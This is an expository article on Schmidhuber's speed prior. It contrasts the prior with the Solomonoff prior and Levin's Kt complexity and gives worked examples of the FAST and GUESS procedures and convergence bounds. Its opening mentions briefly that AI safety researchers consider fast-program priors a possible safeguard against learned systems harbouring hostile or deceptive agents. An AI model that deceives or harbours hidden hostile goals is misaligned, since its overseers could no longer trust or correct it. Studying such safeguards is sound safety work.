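# The speed prior: preferring fast programs in universal induction and in AI safety

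## Universal induction and the case for counting only program length

The speed prior is a probability distribution over strings of data that gives low probability to strings that no program can compute quickly. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2000 and published it under that name in 2002. He intended it as an alternative to the Solomonoff prior, a distribution from the 1960s that depends on how long a program must be to produce the data, but not on how long it must run. Both belong to universal induction, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner with no prior knowledge of a subject should make predictions. Researchers in AI safety have since taken up the preference for fast programs as a possible safeguard against learned systems that contain hostile or deceptive agents.

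The basic task is sequence prediction. Bits arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor gives the probabilities that it will be a 0 or a 1. A record of sunrises is such a sequence, if a 1 stands for a morning when the sun rose. According to *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003), every induction problem can take this form.

Past data can always be continued in more than one way. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), gives the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and proposes 250 as the fifth number, using the formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120, which fits all four numbers. Almost everyone would still answer 10, so the preference for 10 must come from something besides fit. In a Bayesian treatment it comes from the prior, the weight each hypothesis carries before any data come in.

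### Programs as hypotheses

In universal induction, a hypothesis is a program, a finite string of bits that makes a computer print the data. The computer is a universal Turing machine, an idealised device with unlimited memory that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The theory mostly uses a version called a monotone machine. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as having an input tape that it reads in one direction only, an output tape that it writes in one direction only, and work tapes on which it can move both ways. It cannot change a bit it has printed, which suits data that arrive as a stream. A program p prints the string x if the machine has printed x after reading all of p and nothing beyond p. The machine may go on to print more, and it need never halt.

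Now feed the machine coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of 10 bits is 2^(-10). No program for x can be the opening part of another program for x, since the machine would have printed x before it read the rest, and so the chances of the different programs simply add up. The Solomonoff prior M is the total:

M(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(-length of p).

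M(x) is therefore the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits prints something that starts with x.

Why should a shorter program count for more? Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the weighting from indifference. Suppose that some program of at most 100 bits governs the world, and give all 2^100 strings of 100 bits equal weight. A program that needs only 40 of those bits works whatever the other 60 are, so 2^60 of the strings amount to that same program, and its share is 2^60 / 2^100 = 2^(-40). A program that needs 90 bits has only 2^10 such copies. Nobody put a taste for simplicity in at the start, and yet short programs come out ahead. (One can still ask why indifference over bit strings is the right kind of indifference.)

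The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A thousand digits drawn at random have a complexity of about their own length because the program has to contain them all. Since each additional bit halves a program's weight, the shortest program tends to contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(-K(x)).

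The probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x), where xy is x followed by y. For example, a toy machine might have just three programs that print 010101. The first has 4 bits and alternates 0 and 1 for ever. The second has 7 bits and prints 010101 followed by an endless run of 1s. The third has 8 bits, prints 010101 and then computes for ever without printing anything more. Their weights are 16/256, 2/256 and 1/256, so M(010101) is 19/256. Only the first program continues with a 0, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 16/19, or about 84 per cent, and a 1 with probability 2/19, or about 11 per cent. If a 0 does come next, it rules out the second and third programs, and only the alternating program remains.

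The two probabilities in this example add up to 18/19, and the missing 1/19 belongs to the program that never prints another bit. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure, which means that the empty string has a value of at most 1 and the value of any string x is at least the value of x0 plus the value of x1. If both conditions hold with equality, it is an ordinary probability measure. M is only a semimeasure because some programs stop printing after x, and their probability counts toward x but not toward x0 or x1.

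### What its defenders claim for M

The case for M rests on a property called dominance. For any computable probability distribution μ, such as a biased coin or an elaborate model of the weather, there is a constant c such that M(x) is at least c times μ(x) for every string x. The constant depends on μ but not on the data. A second way of writing M, used in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007), shows why. Up to a constant factor, M equals a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below. Each semimeasure ν has weight 2^(-K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any single term, so M(x) is at least 2^(-K(μ)) times μ(x), up to a constant factor. Hutter calls dominance the central ingredient in the proof that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

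Why dominance leads to good prediction is easiest to see for a sequence without randomness. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an entire infinite sequence. M then gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(-100). That probability is the product of the probabilities M gave to each successive bit. Each time M gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half. Since the product never drops below 2^(-100), this can happen at most 100 times. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the sum, over the whole sequence, of the amounts by which M's probability for the actual bit fell short of 1. The sum is at most K times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69 for the 100-bit program.

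The corresponding theorem for sources that contain randomness is Ray Solomonoff's, from 1978, fourteen years after he published the prior. It concerns the squared difference between M's probability for each next bit and the probability under the true distribution μ. The expected sum of these squared differences over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2, plus a constant. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (1999) regards this as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity. The restriction to low complexity matters because the bound is large for a complex source. The bound also does not determine when the errors will occur.

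The total bound is sometimes much too pessimistic, though. For a sequence that keeps repeating one picture with a complexity of a million bits, it allows something like a million errors. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors, which depends on how complex the source is given everything the predictor has already seen. After one full copy of the picture, the predictor only has to learn that the picture repeats, so this bound falls to a small constant.

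They also credit M with handling general laws better than older rules do. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If someone has seen 1,000 ravens from a population of one million, all of them black, the rule gives a probability of 99.9 per cent that the next raven is black, but only about 0.1 per cent that all million are. Under M, the probability of the general law tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate, provided that some computable process generates the observations and no raven of another colour turns up.

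All these results assume that a computable process generates the data, and a critic may doubt that this is true of the world. Defenders have a fairly good reply. Whatever the source, M's accumulated loss, measured as relative entropy, exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on that predictor's complexity. If nature is not computable, M may do badly, but no simple computable predictor would do much better.

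A harder problem is that both K and M depend on the choice of universal machine. The standard answer is that the choice matters only up to a constant. If machine U can run the programs of machine V after first reading an interpreter of c bits, every program for V has a counterpart for U that is c bits longer, and U's prior is at least 2^(-c) times V's prior on every string. The effect of this fixed factor becomes negligible with enough data, but it can dominate early predictions. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, two such predictors can disagree badly over the first thousand bits of a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string has complexity 1 on some machine. They would exclude such machines as unnatural, counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But nobody has agreed on the reference machine, and they admit that choosing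 the most natural one would be circular. They list this as an open problem in the field.

### Programs that print nothing and programs that print too late

A more basic problem with using M is that no algorithm computes it. An algorithm can approximate M(x) by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(-length) to a running total whenever one of them prints x. The total climbs towards M(x) and never overshoots it, but there is no general way to know when to stop. A three-bit program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be stuck in a loop forever, or it may print x at the next step and raise the total by 1/8. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually halt, and the same obstacle applies here. In Schmidhuber's formulation, the programs run in numbered phases with ever larger allowances of time. The total tends to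 M(x), but no computable function of x gives a phase at which it has arrived.

The problem is worse for prediction, which uses the ratio M(xy)/M(x), because the estimates of both terms keep rising as more programs are found. A new program that adds only to the denominator lowers the estimated ratio, while one that adds to both terms raises it. After any amount of computing, the estimated probability of the next bit may still be far too high or too low.

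A cleverer algorithm would not help either. If a program could output M's probabilities, one could use it to build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit with the lower probability. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable and has some finite complexity K. By the argument above, M can give the actual bit a probability of one half or less only about K times on such a sequence, but here it would do so at every step. M therefore cannot be computable, and any predictor that can run, including any prior meant to replace M, must give up part of M's guarantee for all computable sequences.

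Solomonoff did not think the incomputability of his measure, M, was a fatal defect. In 1997 he described M as a kind of "gold standard" for inductive systems. Rathmanner and Hutter defend that view with a comparison to chess. Searching the full tree of moves would yield perfect play, and although no computer will ever do it, the idea still guided the design of the programs that beat the world champion. They argue that in practice there may be little difference between something incomputable and something that would take far too much computation. They also point to methods in use that approximate M, such as choosing the hypothesis that compresses the data best.

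Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual replies to two objections to M conflict. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute M by pointing to computable approximations. But computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so someone who falls back on an approximation can no longer say that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. This seems to me the strongest objection to treating M as an ideal that practice merely falls short of, because it threatens the convergence that made the ideal attractive.

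The other difficulty would remain even if we knew the values of M. M weighs a program by its length alone, so running time has no effect on the weight. Suppose a 300-bit program prints a 1,000-bit string x after 2^500 steps, while a 400-bit program prints it after 2^30 steps, about a billion. An ordinary computer can run the second program in seconds. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of some 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. At that rate, a one-kilogram computer would need about 3 × 10^99 seconds to run the first program, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. M nevertheless gives the slow program 2^100 times the weight of the fast one. If the two disagree about the bit that follows x, and the other programs have negligible weight, M gives the slow program's prediction a probability of almost 1. Running times can be much longer still, since for some strings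 the running time of the shortest program grows faster than any computable function.

### Levin's way of charging for time

A way to put a price on running time already existed. Leonid Levin, who also repaired technical faults in Solomonoff's original definition, measured a string by length and time together. Its Kt complexity is

Kt(x) is the smallest value of (length of p) + log2(number of steps p takes to print x) over all programs p that print x.

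Adding one bit to a program's length carries the same penalty as doubling its running time. Besides the two programs above, a third program for the 1,000-bit string x contains a literal copy of x and prints it. This program needs about 1,020 bits because it must also mark where the string ends, and we assume it takes 2^10 steps.

| Program for x | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log2(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
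| Short and very slow | 300 | 2^500 | 800 |
| Longer and fast | 400 | 2^30 | 430 |
| Spells x out | 1,020 | 2^10 | 1,030 |

If these are the only serious candidates, the slow program sets the Kolmogorov complexity of x at 300, and the fast one sets its Kt complexity at 430. Kt still penalizes time only mildly. The slow program would run longer than the universe will last, yet it has a lower Kt score than the program that copies out the data almost instantly, because the logarithm turns 2^500 steps into only 500 bits.

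Even a mild penalty on running time is enough to avoid the halting problem. Once we have found the program with a score of 430, a 300-bit program can only beat it by finishing in fewer than 2^130 steps. If it hasn't finished by then, we can abandon it without knowing whether it would ever have printed x. Every program shorter than 430 bits has such a deadline, and we can rule out all other programs immediately. Kt complexity is therefore computable, though the deadlines are far too long for anyone to compute it this way in practice.

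Levin used the same trade-off in a search method. Levin search looks for a program whose output passes a quick test, such as being a pair of factors of a large number. In phase i, it runs each program of length l, up to length i, for at most 2^(i-l) steps. A program one bit longer gets half the time, and every program's time limit doubles from one phase to the next. Because the weights 2^(-l) add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all phases through phase i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). If a 20-bit program solves the problem in 2^20 steps, about a million, it succeeds by phase 40, so the whole search takes fewer than 2^41 steps. That bound is about two million times the running time of the program itself. The factor depends only on the program's length, so it stays the same when the numbers to be factored get larger. Schmidhuber later started from this scheme, without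 the test, to develop his own prior.

Kt complexity scores a string by its single best program, and Levin search returns a solution, but neither gives the probability of the next bit. That requires a prior that penalizes every program for its running time, so that its predictions are computable and do not depend on programs that nobody could ever run.

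## Schmidhuber's proposal: weighting data by the fastest way to compute them

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative came from a question he had taken up two years earlier, which was how to write the fastest single program that computes everything computable. He adapted an answer from Levin search and used that program to define a prior, giving strings higher probability the earlier the program computes them.

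### Running every program at once

A crude way to produce every string is to list them in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on. Schmidhuber calls this ALPHABET. It is very slow even for simple strings. A string of n 1s comes last among the 2^n strings of its length, so ALPHABET takes on the order of n × 2^n steps to reach it. A short program with a loop can print it in about n steps.

Running programs works better than listing strings. The usual method is to interleave the programs, which is called dovetailing, because if they ran one after another, the first one that looped forever would block the rest. In a version that Schmidhuber calls SIMPLE, program 1 executes an instruction at every second step, program 2 at every second of the remaining steps, and so on. Program k therefore receives a fixed fraction of all steps, 2^(-k). If it prints the first n bits of some string within f(n)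 of its own instructions, those bits appear after about 2^k × f(n) steps of SIMPLE. The factor 2^k may be enormous, but it does not grow with n. For the run of 1s, SIMPLE needs a number of steps proportional to n, even though it is also running every other program.

SIMPLE has two weaknesses. First, it allots time according to a program's place in the list, and place numbers quickly become large. There are 1,022 strings of 1 to 9 bits, so if the list is ordered by length, a 10-bit program comes no earlier than place 1,023 and gets at most a fraction 2^(-1023) of the steps. Second, SIMPLE must keep the unfinished state of every program in memory. A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time, so it may spend much of its time moving between one program's storage and another's.

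Schmidhuber's replacement, FAST, is Levin search without the test for a solution. It keeps the same phases and step budget: in phase i, a program of length l gets 2^(i-l) steps, so a 10-bit program gets 2^(i-10). FAST writes the programs' outputs side by side on the tape, separated by blanks. Each phase restarts every program from the beginning, so FAST doesn't have to store unfinished computations.

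### Phase 4 by hand

The budgets in phase 4 are small enough to write out.

| Length of program | Steps for each | Bit strings of this length | Steps for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The total is 64 steps. This table follows Filan and colleagues in counting every bit string as a program, which gives i × 2^i steps for phase i. If no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes only 2^i steps, or 16 here. For instance, if the single bit 0 is a complete program, the machine never reads a second bit after it, so 00, 01 and 010 are not separate programs and take no extra time.

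In phase 5, programs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits get 16, 8, 4 and 2 steps, and programs of 5 bits get their first step. The phase repeats everything phase 4 did, but, as in Levin search, this repetition at most doubles the total computation.

A program of l bits that prints x in t steps succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^(i-l) is at least t, or equivalently, l + log2(t) is at most i. Kt(x) is the minimum of l + log2(t) over all programs that print x, so x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. By then FAST has taken fewer than 2^(l+2) × t steps. As in Levin search, the slowdown depends only on the program's length, so FAST produces every string as quickly as that string's fastest program does, up to a constant factor. (If we count every bit string as a program, the factor also grows with the logarithm of the running time.) No other way of interleaving programs can improve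 on this order of growth.

FAST also prints the opening bits of sequences that no program computes, such as Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Each string of n bits has a slightly longer program that contains a literal copy of it, so FAST prints every such string within roughly n × 2^n steps, the same as ALPHABET. The first n bits of Ω are among these strings, but there is no fast way to tell which string they are. FAST beats ALPHABET only on strings that have a quicker program than one containing a literal copy.

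### The postulate and the definition

Schmidhuber links probability to time by supposing that some machine computed the data deterministically. The machine presumably had limited resources, so outputs that take very long to compute should be rare. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all data that the most efficient method of computing everything cannot produce within time t should be inversely proportional to t. For example, data that need more than a million steps have, in total, a thousandth of the probability of data that need more than a thousand steps.

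In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) later changed the wording to say that data incomputable within time t "by any method" have a probability "at most inversely proportional to t", which makes 1/t an upper bound. The argument from limited resources does not by itself determine this rate. A probability that fell as 1/t² or as the square root of 1/t would also make data that take a long time to compute rare. The rate 1/t is attractive because doubling the time halves the probability.

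The postulate determines the weight of each phase of FAST. FAST finishes phase i after roughly 2^i steps, so data that it cannot compute in that time first appear in a later phase. Under the postulate, the data that first appear after phase i have total probability 2^(-i), and those that first appear after phase i-1 have twice that. The difference, 2^(-i), is the weight of phase i. Phase 1 therefore has weight 1/2, phase 2 has 1/4, phase 3 has 1/8, and the weights add up to 1.

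Within a phase, Schmidhuber weights programs as Solomonoff did. Let S_i(x) be the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p that print x in phase i, with S_i equal to 1 for the empty string. The speed prior is

S(x) = the sum, over i = 1, 2, 3, ..., of 2^(-i) × S_i(x).

Filan and colleagues write it S_Fast, which distinguishes it from their own variant.

Under this definition, S_i(x) rises towards M(x) as i grows. Schmidhuber suggests thinking of M as a version of FAST that picks a phase at random but gives probability zero to every phase whose number can be computed. All the probability then lies with phases that consume unlimited resources. He argues that, from a computational point of view, these are exactly the phases that should have probability zero.

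To see how the weights work, suppose only two programs print a string x. Program A is 3 bits long and takes 4,000 steps. Program B is 6 bits long and takes 16 steps.

| Program | Length | Steps | First phase in which it prints x | Weight in M | Weight in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4,000 | 15 | 2^(-3) | 2^(-17) |
| B | 6 | 16 | 10 | 2^(-6) | 2^(-15) |

B needs 16 steps, and a 6-bit program first gets that many in phase 10, where it contributes 2^(-10) × 2^(-6) = 2^(-16). It prints x again in every later phase, and each contribution is half the previous one, so the total is twice the first, or 2^(-15). The same calculation for A gives 2^(-17). M gives the short program, A, 8 times the weight of B, while S gives the fast program, B, 4 times the weight of A. Program length still matters in S, because a longer program with the same running time finishes in a later phase and also has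 less weight within each phase.

The string x does not appear before phase Kt(x), and the programs for x never have a total weight above 1 within a phase, so S(x) is at most 2 × 2^(-Kt(x)). A string with high Kt complexity therefore always has low probability.

Like M, S is a semimeasure that loses probability when programs stop printing, but S also loses probability because every phase cuts off programs that would have printed forever, such as a loop that alternates 0 and 1. Any infinite sequence therefore has probability zero under S, whereas M gives every computable infinite sequence a positive probability. One can still predict the next bit by comparing S(x0) with S(x1) and ignoring the lost probability.

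### Drawing from the prior with a coin

A person with a fair coin and a universal machine can draw a sample from S using a procedure called GUESS. The person first tosses the coin until it comes up heads. If that takes i tosses, the time limit is 2^i steps. The machine then starts running with an empty input tape. Each time it needs another program bit, the person tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the time limit. The run ends when the total number of steps exceeds the current limit.

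If the first tosses are three tails and then heads, i is 4 and t is 16. t drops to 8 after the machine reads its first program bit and to 4 after the second. A two-bit program therefore has 4 steps, as in phase 4 of FAST. Halving t divides the time equally between the programs that continue with a 0 and those that continue with a 1. Since the coin picks phase i with probability 2^(-i) and a given program of l bits with probability 2^(-l), the probability that the output starts with x is S(x).

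The expected running time of GUESS is infinite, even though every run stops and most stop after a few steps. Before any halving, the budget is 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. Halving the budget doesn't make the average finite. If some 3-bit program loops forever, for example, it is chosen with probability 1/8 and uses an eighth of the original budget, so each possible value of i still adds 1/64. This follows from the rate in the postulate. The average would be finite if the phases had weights proportional to 4^(-i), which corresponds to 1/t².

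Schmidhuber's 2003 version of GUESS does not set the time budget in advance. The run starts with a budget of one step, and each time the budget runs out, a coin toss decides whether to double it or end the run. The probabilities are the same as with a budget set in advance, up to constant factors.

### What happens to programs that never finish

M is hard to approximate because a program that has printed nothing so far might still print x and add its full weight to the total. FAST does not solve the halting problem or detect when a program is stuck in a loop, but it limits the steps each program gets in each phase. A 3-bit program that loops gets 2^(i-3) steps in phase i, which is one eighth of 2^i. When those steps run out, FAST stops the program and restarts it in the next phase with twice as many. The program wastes its steps in every phase, but it never prevents other programs from getting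 theirs.

A program that has printed nothing so far also cannot change an estimate of S(x) much. After FAST completes phase k, the remaining phases have weights 2^(-(k+1)), 2^(-(k+2)) and so on, which add up to 2^(-k). Filan and colleagues point out that, because S_i(x) is never more than 1, these phases together can add at most 2^(-k) to S(x), however many programs have yet to print x. The silent 3-bit program could add 1/8 to M(x) at any moment, but if it has printed nothing by the end of phase 20, it can add at most 1/8 of 2^(-20) to S(x), or about one eight-millionth.

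We can therefore find S(x) to within 1 per cent by running the phases in order, adding up the contributions, and stopping as soon as 2^(-k) is less than 1 per cent of the running total. This procedure always stops, because some program contains a literal copy of x, so S(x) is greater than zero. In the example with programs A and B, S(x) is 2^(-15) + 2^(-17). Phase 22 is enough, since 2^(-22) is about 0.6 per cent of that sum, and FAST finishes that phase in fewer than 2^23 steps in total, or about eight million.

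S(x0) and S(x1) can both be approximated to any desired accuracy, so the ratio used for prediction can be too. This is not possible for M. To find the more likely next bit, one refines both estimates until it is clear which is larger. An exact tie would make this run forever, but both guesses would then be equally good, so it is safe to stop once the difference is negligible. The running time can grow exponentially with the length of the data.

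*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) replaces S with a finite version restricted to programs of a fixed length, because running every program for every length of time is impractical. According to the paper, this version is not guaranteed to converge to S. The error bound of 2^(-k) therefore no longer applies.

### Why slow programs drop out

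S discounts slow programs, and Schmidhuber also proves that programs much slower than the fastest known one become negligible as the data grow.

Suppose a single finite program prints the first n bits of an infinite sequence within f(n) steps, for every n. Let g(n) be any function that grows faster, so that f(n)/g(n) tends to zero. For example, f(n) might be n² and g(n) might be n³. The theorem compares programs that need at least g(n) steps to print the first n bits with programs that need at most f(n). As n increases, the slower programs' contribution to S, divided by the faster programs' contribution, tends to zero.

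The proof bounds the weight of the phases and the weight of the programs within each phase separately. A program that needs g(n) steps cannot succeed before phase log2(g(n)), because every program gets fewer than 2^i steps in phase i. The phases from that point on have a total weight of at most 2/g(n). Within each phase, the weights of all the programs that print the same string add up to at most 1, because none of them is a prefix of another. The slow programs therefore contribute at most 2/g(n) in total, no matter how many there are.

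The fast program p, on the other hand, succeeds by phase l + log2(f(n)), rounded up. From there on it contributes at least 2^(-2l)/f(n). Dividing the first bound by the second gives

slow contribution / fast contribution ≤ 2^(2l+1) × f(n)/g(n).

The first factor on the right is fixed and the second tends to zero, which proves the theorem. Filan and colleagues prove the same result for their variant with a very similar argument. They regard this theorem and the 1/t bound as the two properties that make a distribution a speed prior, and they knew of no distributions with both besides Schmidhuber's and their own.

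The fixed factor can be very large. If p has 20 bits and the running times are n² and n³, the bound is 2^41/n, which falls below 1 per cent only when n exceeds 2.2 × 10^14 bits, or about 27 terabytes of data. Slow programs may well become negligible much sooner, but this argument doesn't show that they do. It also doesn't show that a program that is always a thousand times slower than p becomes negligible, because f(n)/g(n) is then 1/1000 for every n.

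Schmidhuber turns the theorem into a prediction rule by using FAST as the standard of comparison. FAST reaches the first n bits of the sequence in a number of steps proportional to 2^Kt, where Kt is the Kt complexity of those bits. He concludes that, in the limit of long data, the continuation is computable on that time scale with probability 1. Given observed data x, the rule is then to predict the continuation y that minimizes Kt(xy).

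For instance, let x be a million alternating bits, and suppose a 30-bit loop prints them in about 2^21 steps, for a score of 51. A program that alternates for exactly a million bits and then breaks the pattern would have to contain the number one million, which takes roughly 20 more bits, and count up to it. Its score is over 70, so the rule predicts that the alternation continues.

With short data, the rule can disagree with S, the prior it comes from. Suppose that the best program for the continuation 0 is 10 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, and the best program for the continuation 1 is 20 bits long and takes 2^5 steps. Their scores are 30 and 25, so the rule predicts a 1. Under S, the first program has weight 2^(-39) and the second 2^(-44), so S gives the 0 about 32 times as much probability if no other programs matter. They disagree because S penalizes length twice, as in the example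 of programs A and B. As the data grow, the running times increase while the lengths of the competing programs stay fixed, so differences in speed eventually outweigh differences in length.

### Search systems of the same family

Schmidhuber used a version of GUESS before he defined the speed prior. In papers from 1995 and 1997, he searched for the weights of small neural networks by generating random programs that wrote out the weights. The programs were in a language resembling assembly code, and the search gave each one a random time limit, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike GUESS, the search tested each output, and a program succeeded if its network correctly classified a small set of training examples. He then tested the networks on a much larger set of unseen cases. Schmidhuber reports that, on several toy problems, they generalised far better than networks trained by the standard methods.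 These problems were small and had simple solutions, and this kind of search should do best on such problems.

Levin search struggles with larger problems because of its constant factor, which is about 2^500 for a program of 500 bits. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), Schmidhuber quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Hutter's method, presented in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* (2002), reduces the slowdown factor to below 5. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that a candidate program is correct and runs within a certain time, and it concentrates on the programs with the best proven bounds. But the proof search adds a fixed delay, which may again be huge. In *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous* (2010), Schmidhuber concedes that both methods may be viewed as "academic exercises".

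The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, solves a series of tasks in order and tries to reduce the constant by reusing earlier solutions. For each new task, it spends half of the search time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, and the other half on programs with any beginning. The search finds a new solution quickly if the old one helps, and takes only about twice as long if it doesn't. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow it, and so redirect the rest of the search. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is essentially only 8 times slower than an ideal searcher, one that never spends more time on a program than the program's probability times the total search time.

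Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 consecutive tasks. The first 30 required it to write k 1s followed by k 2s, for k from 1 to 30, and it found a general solution in about a third of a day on an ordinary personal computer. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^30 - 1 moves, more than a billion. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solved every puzzle up to that size. It had reused part of its solution to the first 30 tasks in a program that altered the instruction probabilities, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. However, the two families of tasks were well matched to each other and to the starting language, because both have short recursive solutions and Schmidhuber had included instructions for defining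 and calling recursive functions in that language.

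## How length and running time combine in two versions of the prior

The speed prior penalises programs for length as well as running time. Without the length penalty, every string would have infinite weight, and no rescaling could turn such weights into probabilities. Suppose a program that prints a string x in t steps had weight 1/t, whatever its length. Some programs for x skip the next 100 bits of their own text and then print x. Those bits can be anything, so there are 2^100 such programs. If each takes 1,000 steps, their weights add up to more than 10^27. Programs that skip 200 bits add far more, and a program can skip any number of bits.

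A steeper penalty on running time, such as 1/t², does not help, because each extra bit of padding doubles the number of programs and adds only about one step to their running time. A penalty on length can keep the total weight finite. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (Baez and Stay, 2010) assigns each program an interval between 0 and 1. For example, the program 101 gets all the numbers whose binary expansion starts with 0.101, an interval of width 1/8. If no program is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so the weights 2^(-length) add up to at most 1.

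They also cite Tadaki's result that 2 is the smallest factor per bit that works. If each bit divided the weight by only 1.9, the programs with n bits of padding would have a total weight of roughly (2/1.9)^n, which grows without limit even when divided by a running time proportional to n.

Baez and Stay state that a penalty on the logarithm of running time is enough on machines where a program takes at least as many steps as it has bits. The padded programs are a counterexample for weights such as 1/t. The claim is true for the weight 2^(-t), but only because 2^(-t) is then at most 2^(-length), so it still penalizes length. That weight would also be far too harsh, since each additional step would halve a program's weight, just as an additional bit does under 2^(-length).

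The length penalty makes the total weight of all halting programs finite, and the time penalty makes it computable. If each extra bit halves a program's weight and running time isn't penalized, the total is Chaitin's Ω, which no algorithm can compute. Baez and Stay show that multiplying each weight by any fixed negative power of the running time, even one close to zero, makes the total computable.

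### Two formulas

Filan and colleagues define their variant by dividing each term of M by the program's running time:

S_Kt(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(-|p|) / t(p,x).

Here |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p,x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each term equals 2^(-(|p| + log2 t(p,x))). Levin's Kt complexity, Kt(x), is the smallest value of |p| + log2 t(p,x) over all programs p that print x, so the largest term is 2^(-Kt(x)). Similarly, the largest term of M is 2^(-L), where L is the length of the shortest program for x.

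For a small enough programming language, one can compute such weights by listing the programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for a language with five instructions and a halt symbol, up to a maximum program length, and records the length-only and time-penalised weights of every output.

Schmidhuber defined S_Fast through the phases of FAST, but it has a similar formula. A program of l bits that prints x in t steps contributes 2 × 2^(-i) × 2^(-l) in total, where i is the first phase in which it succeeds, or l + log2(t) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than 1, so 2^(-i) lies between half of 2^(-l)/t and the whole of it, and the total lies between 2^(-2l)/t and twice that. Hence, up to a factor of at most 2,

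S_Fast(x) = the sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(-2|p|) / t(p,x).

A program's length counts twice, through the phase number and through the program's weight within the phase. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes this as a monkey at a keyboard that must type the maximum running time before the program.

We can remove the second penalty for length by counting the programs that print x in each phase instead of adding up their weights 2^(-|p|). Filan and colleagues prove that multiplying the count for each phase i by 2^(-i) and summing over all phases gives S_Kt(x), up to a constant factor.

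One extra bit of program therefore lowers a program's weight as much as doubling its running time under S_Kt, and as much as quadrupling it under S_Fast. For example, adding a 20-bit shortcut to a program raises its weight under S_Kt only if the shortcut makes it more than 2^20 (about a million) times faster, and under S_Fast only if it makes it more than 2^40 (about a trillion) times faster.

### The same two programs under three priors

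Suppose program A is 10 bits long and prints some data in 2^30 steps, while program B is 30 bits long and prints the same data in 2^6 steps. On a computer that performs a million steps per second, A takes about 18 minutes and B takes 64 microseconds.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Preferred program |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(-10) | 2^(-30) | A, by 2^20 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2^(-40) | 2^(-36) | B, by 16 to 1 |
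| S_Fast | 2^(-50) | 2^(-66) | A, by 2^16 to 1 |

S_Fast favours A here, as M does, although A takes almost 17 million times as long as B. If the two programs disagree about the next bit, can print it in little extra time, and no other program has significant weight, S_Kt gives B's prediction a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, while S_Fast gives A's prediction more than 99.99 per cent.

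Which program has more weight can change as the sequence gets longer. Suppose A now takes n² steps to print the first n bits of a sequence, and B takes n steps. Under S_Kt, the weight of B divided by the weight of A is n/2^20, so B outweighs A once n exceeds 2^20 bits (about 131 kilobytes). Under S_Fast, the ratio is n/2^40, so B outweighs A only once n exceeds 2^40 bits (about 137 gigabytes). Under M, A always outweighs B by 2^20 to 1.

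B's weight may never catch up with A's if B is faster only by a constant factor. If A always takes 1,000 times as many steps as B, A's weight is about 1,000 times B's under S_Kt and about a billion times B's under S_Fast, however long the data is.

The two speed priors differ most on data that have no short program. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) discusses the problem of producing an n-bit prime without random numbers. The fastest known method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so for n = 1,000 a short program can print a 1,000-bit prime in about 2^500 steps. If that program is 100 bits long, its weight is 2^(-600) under S_Kt and 2^(-700) under S_Fast.

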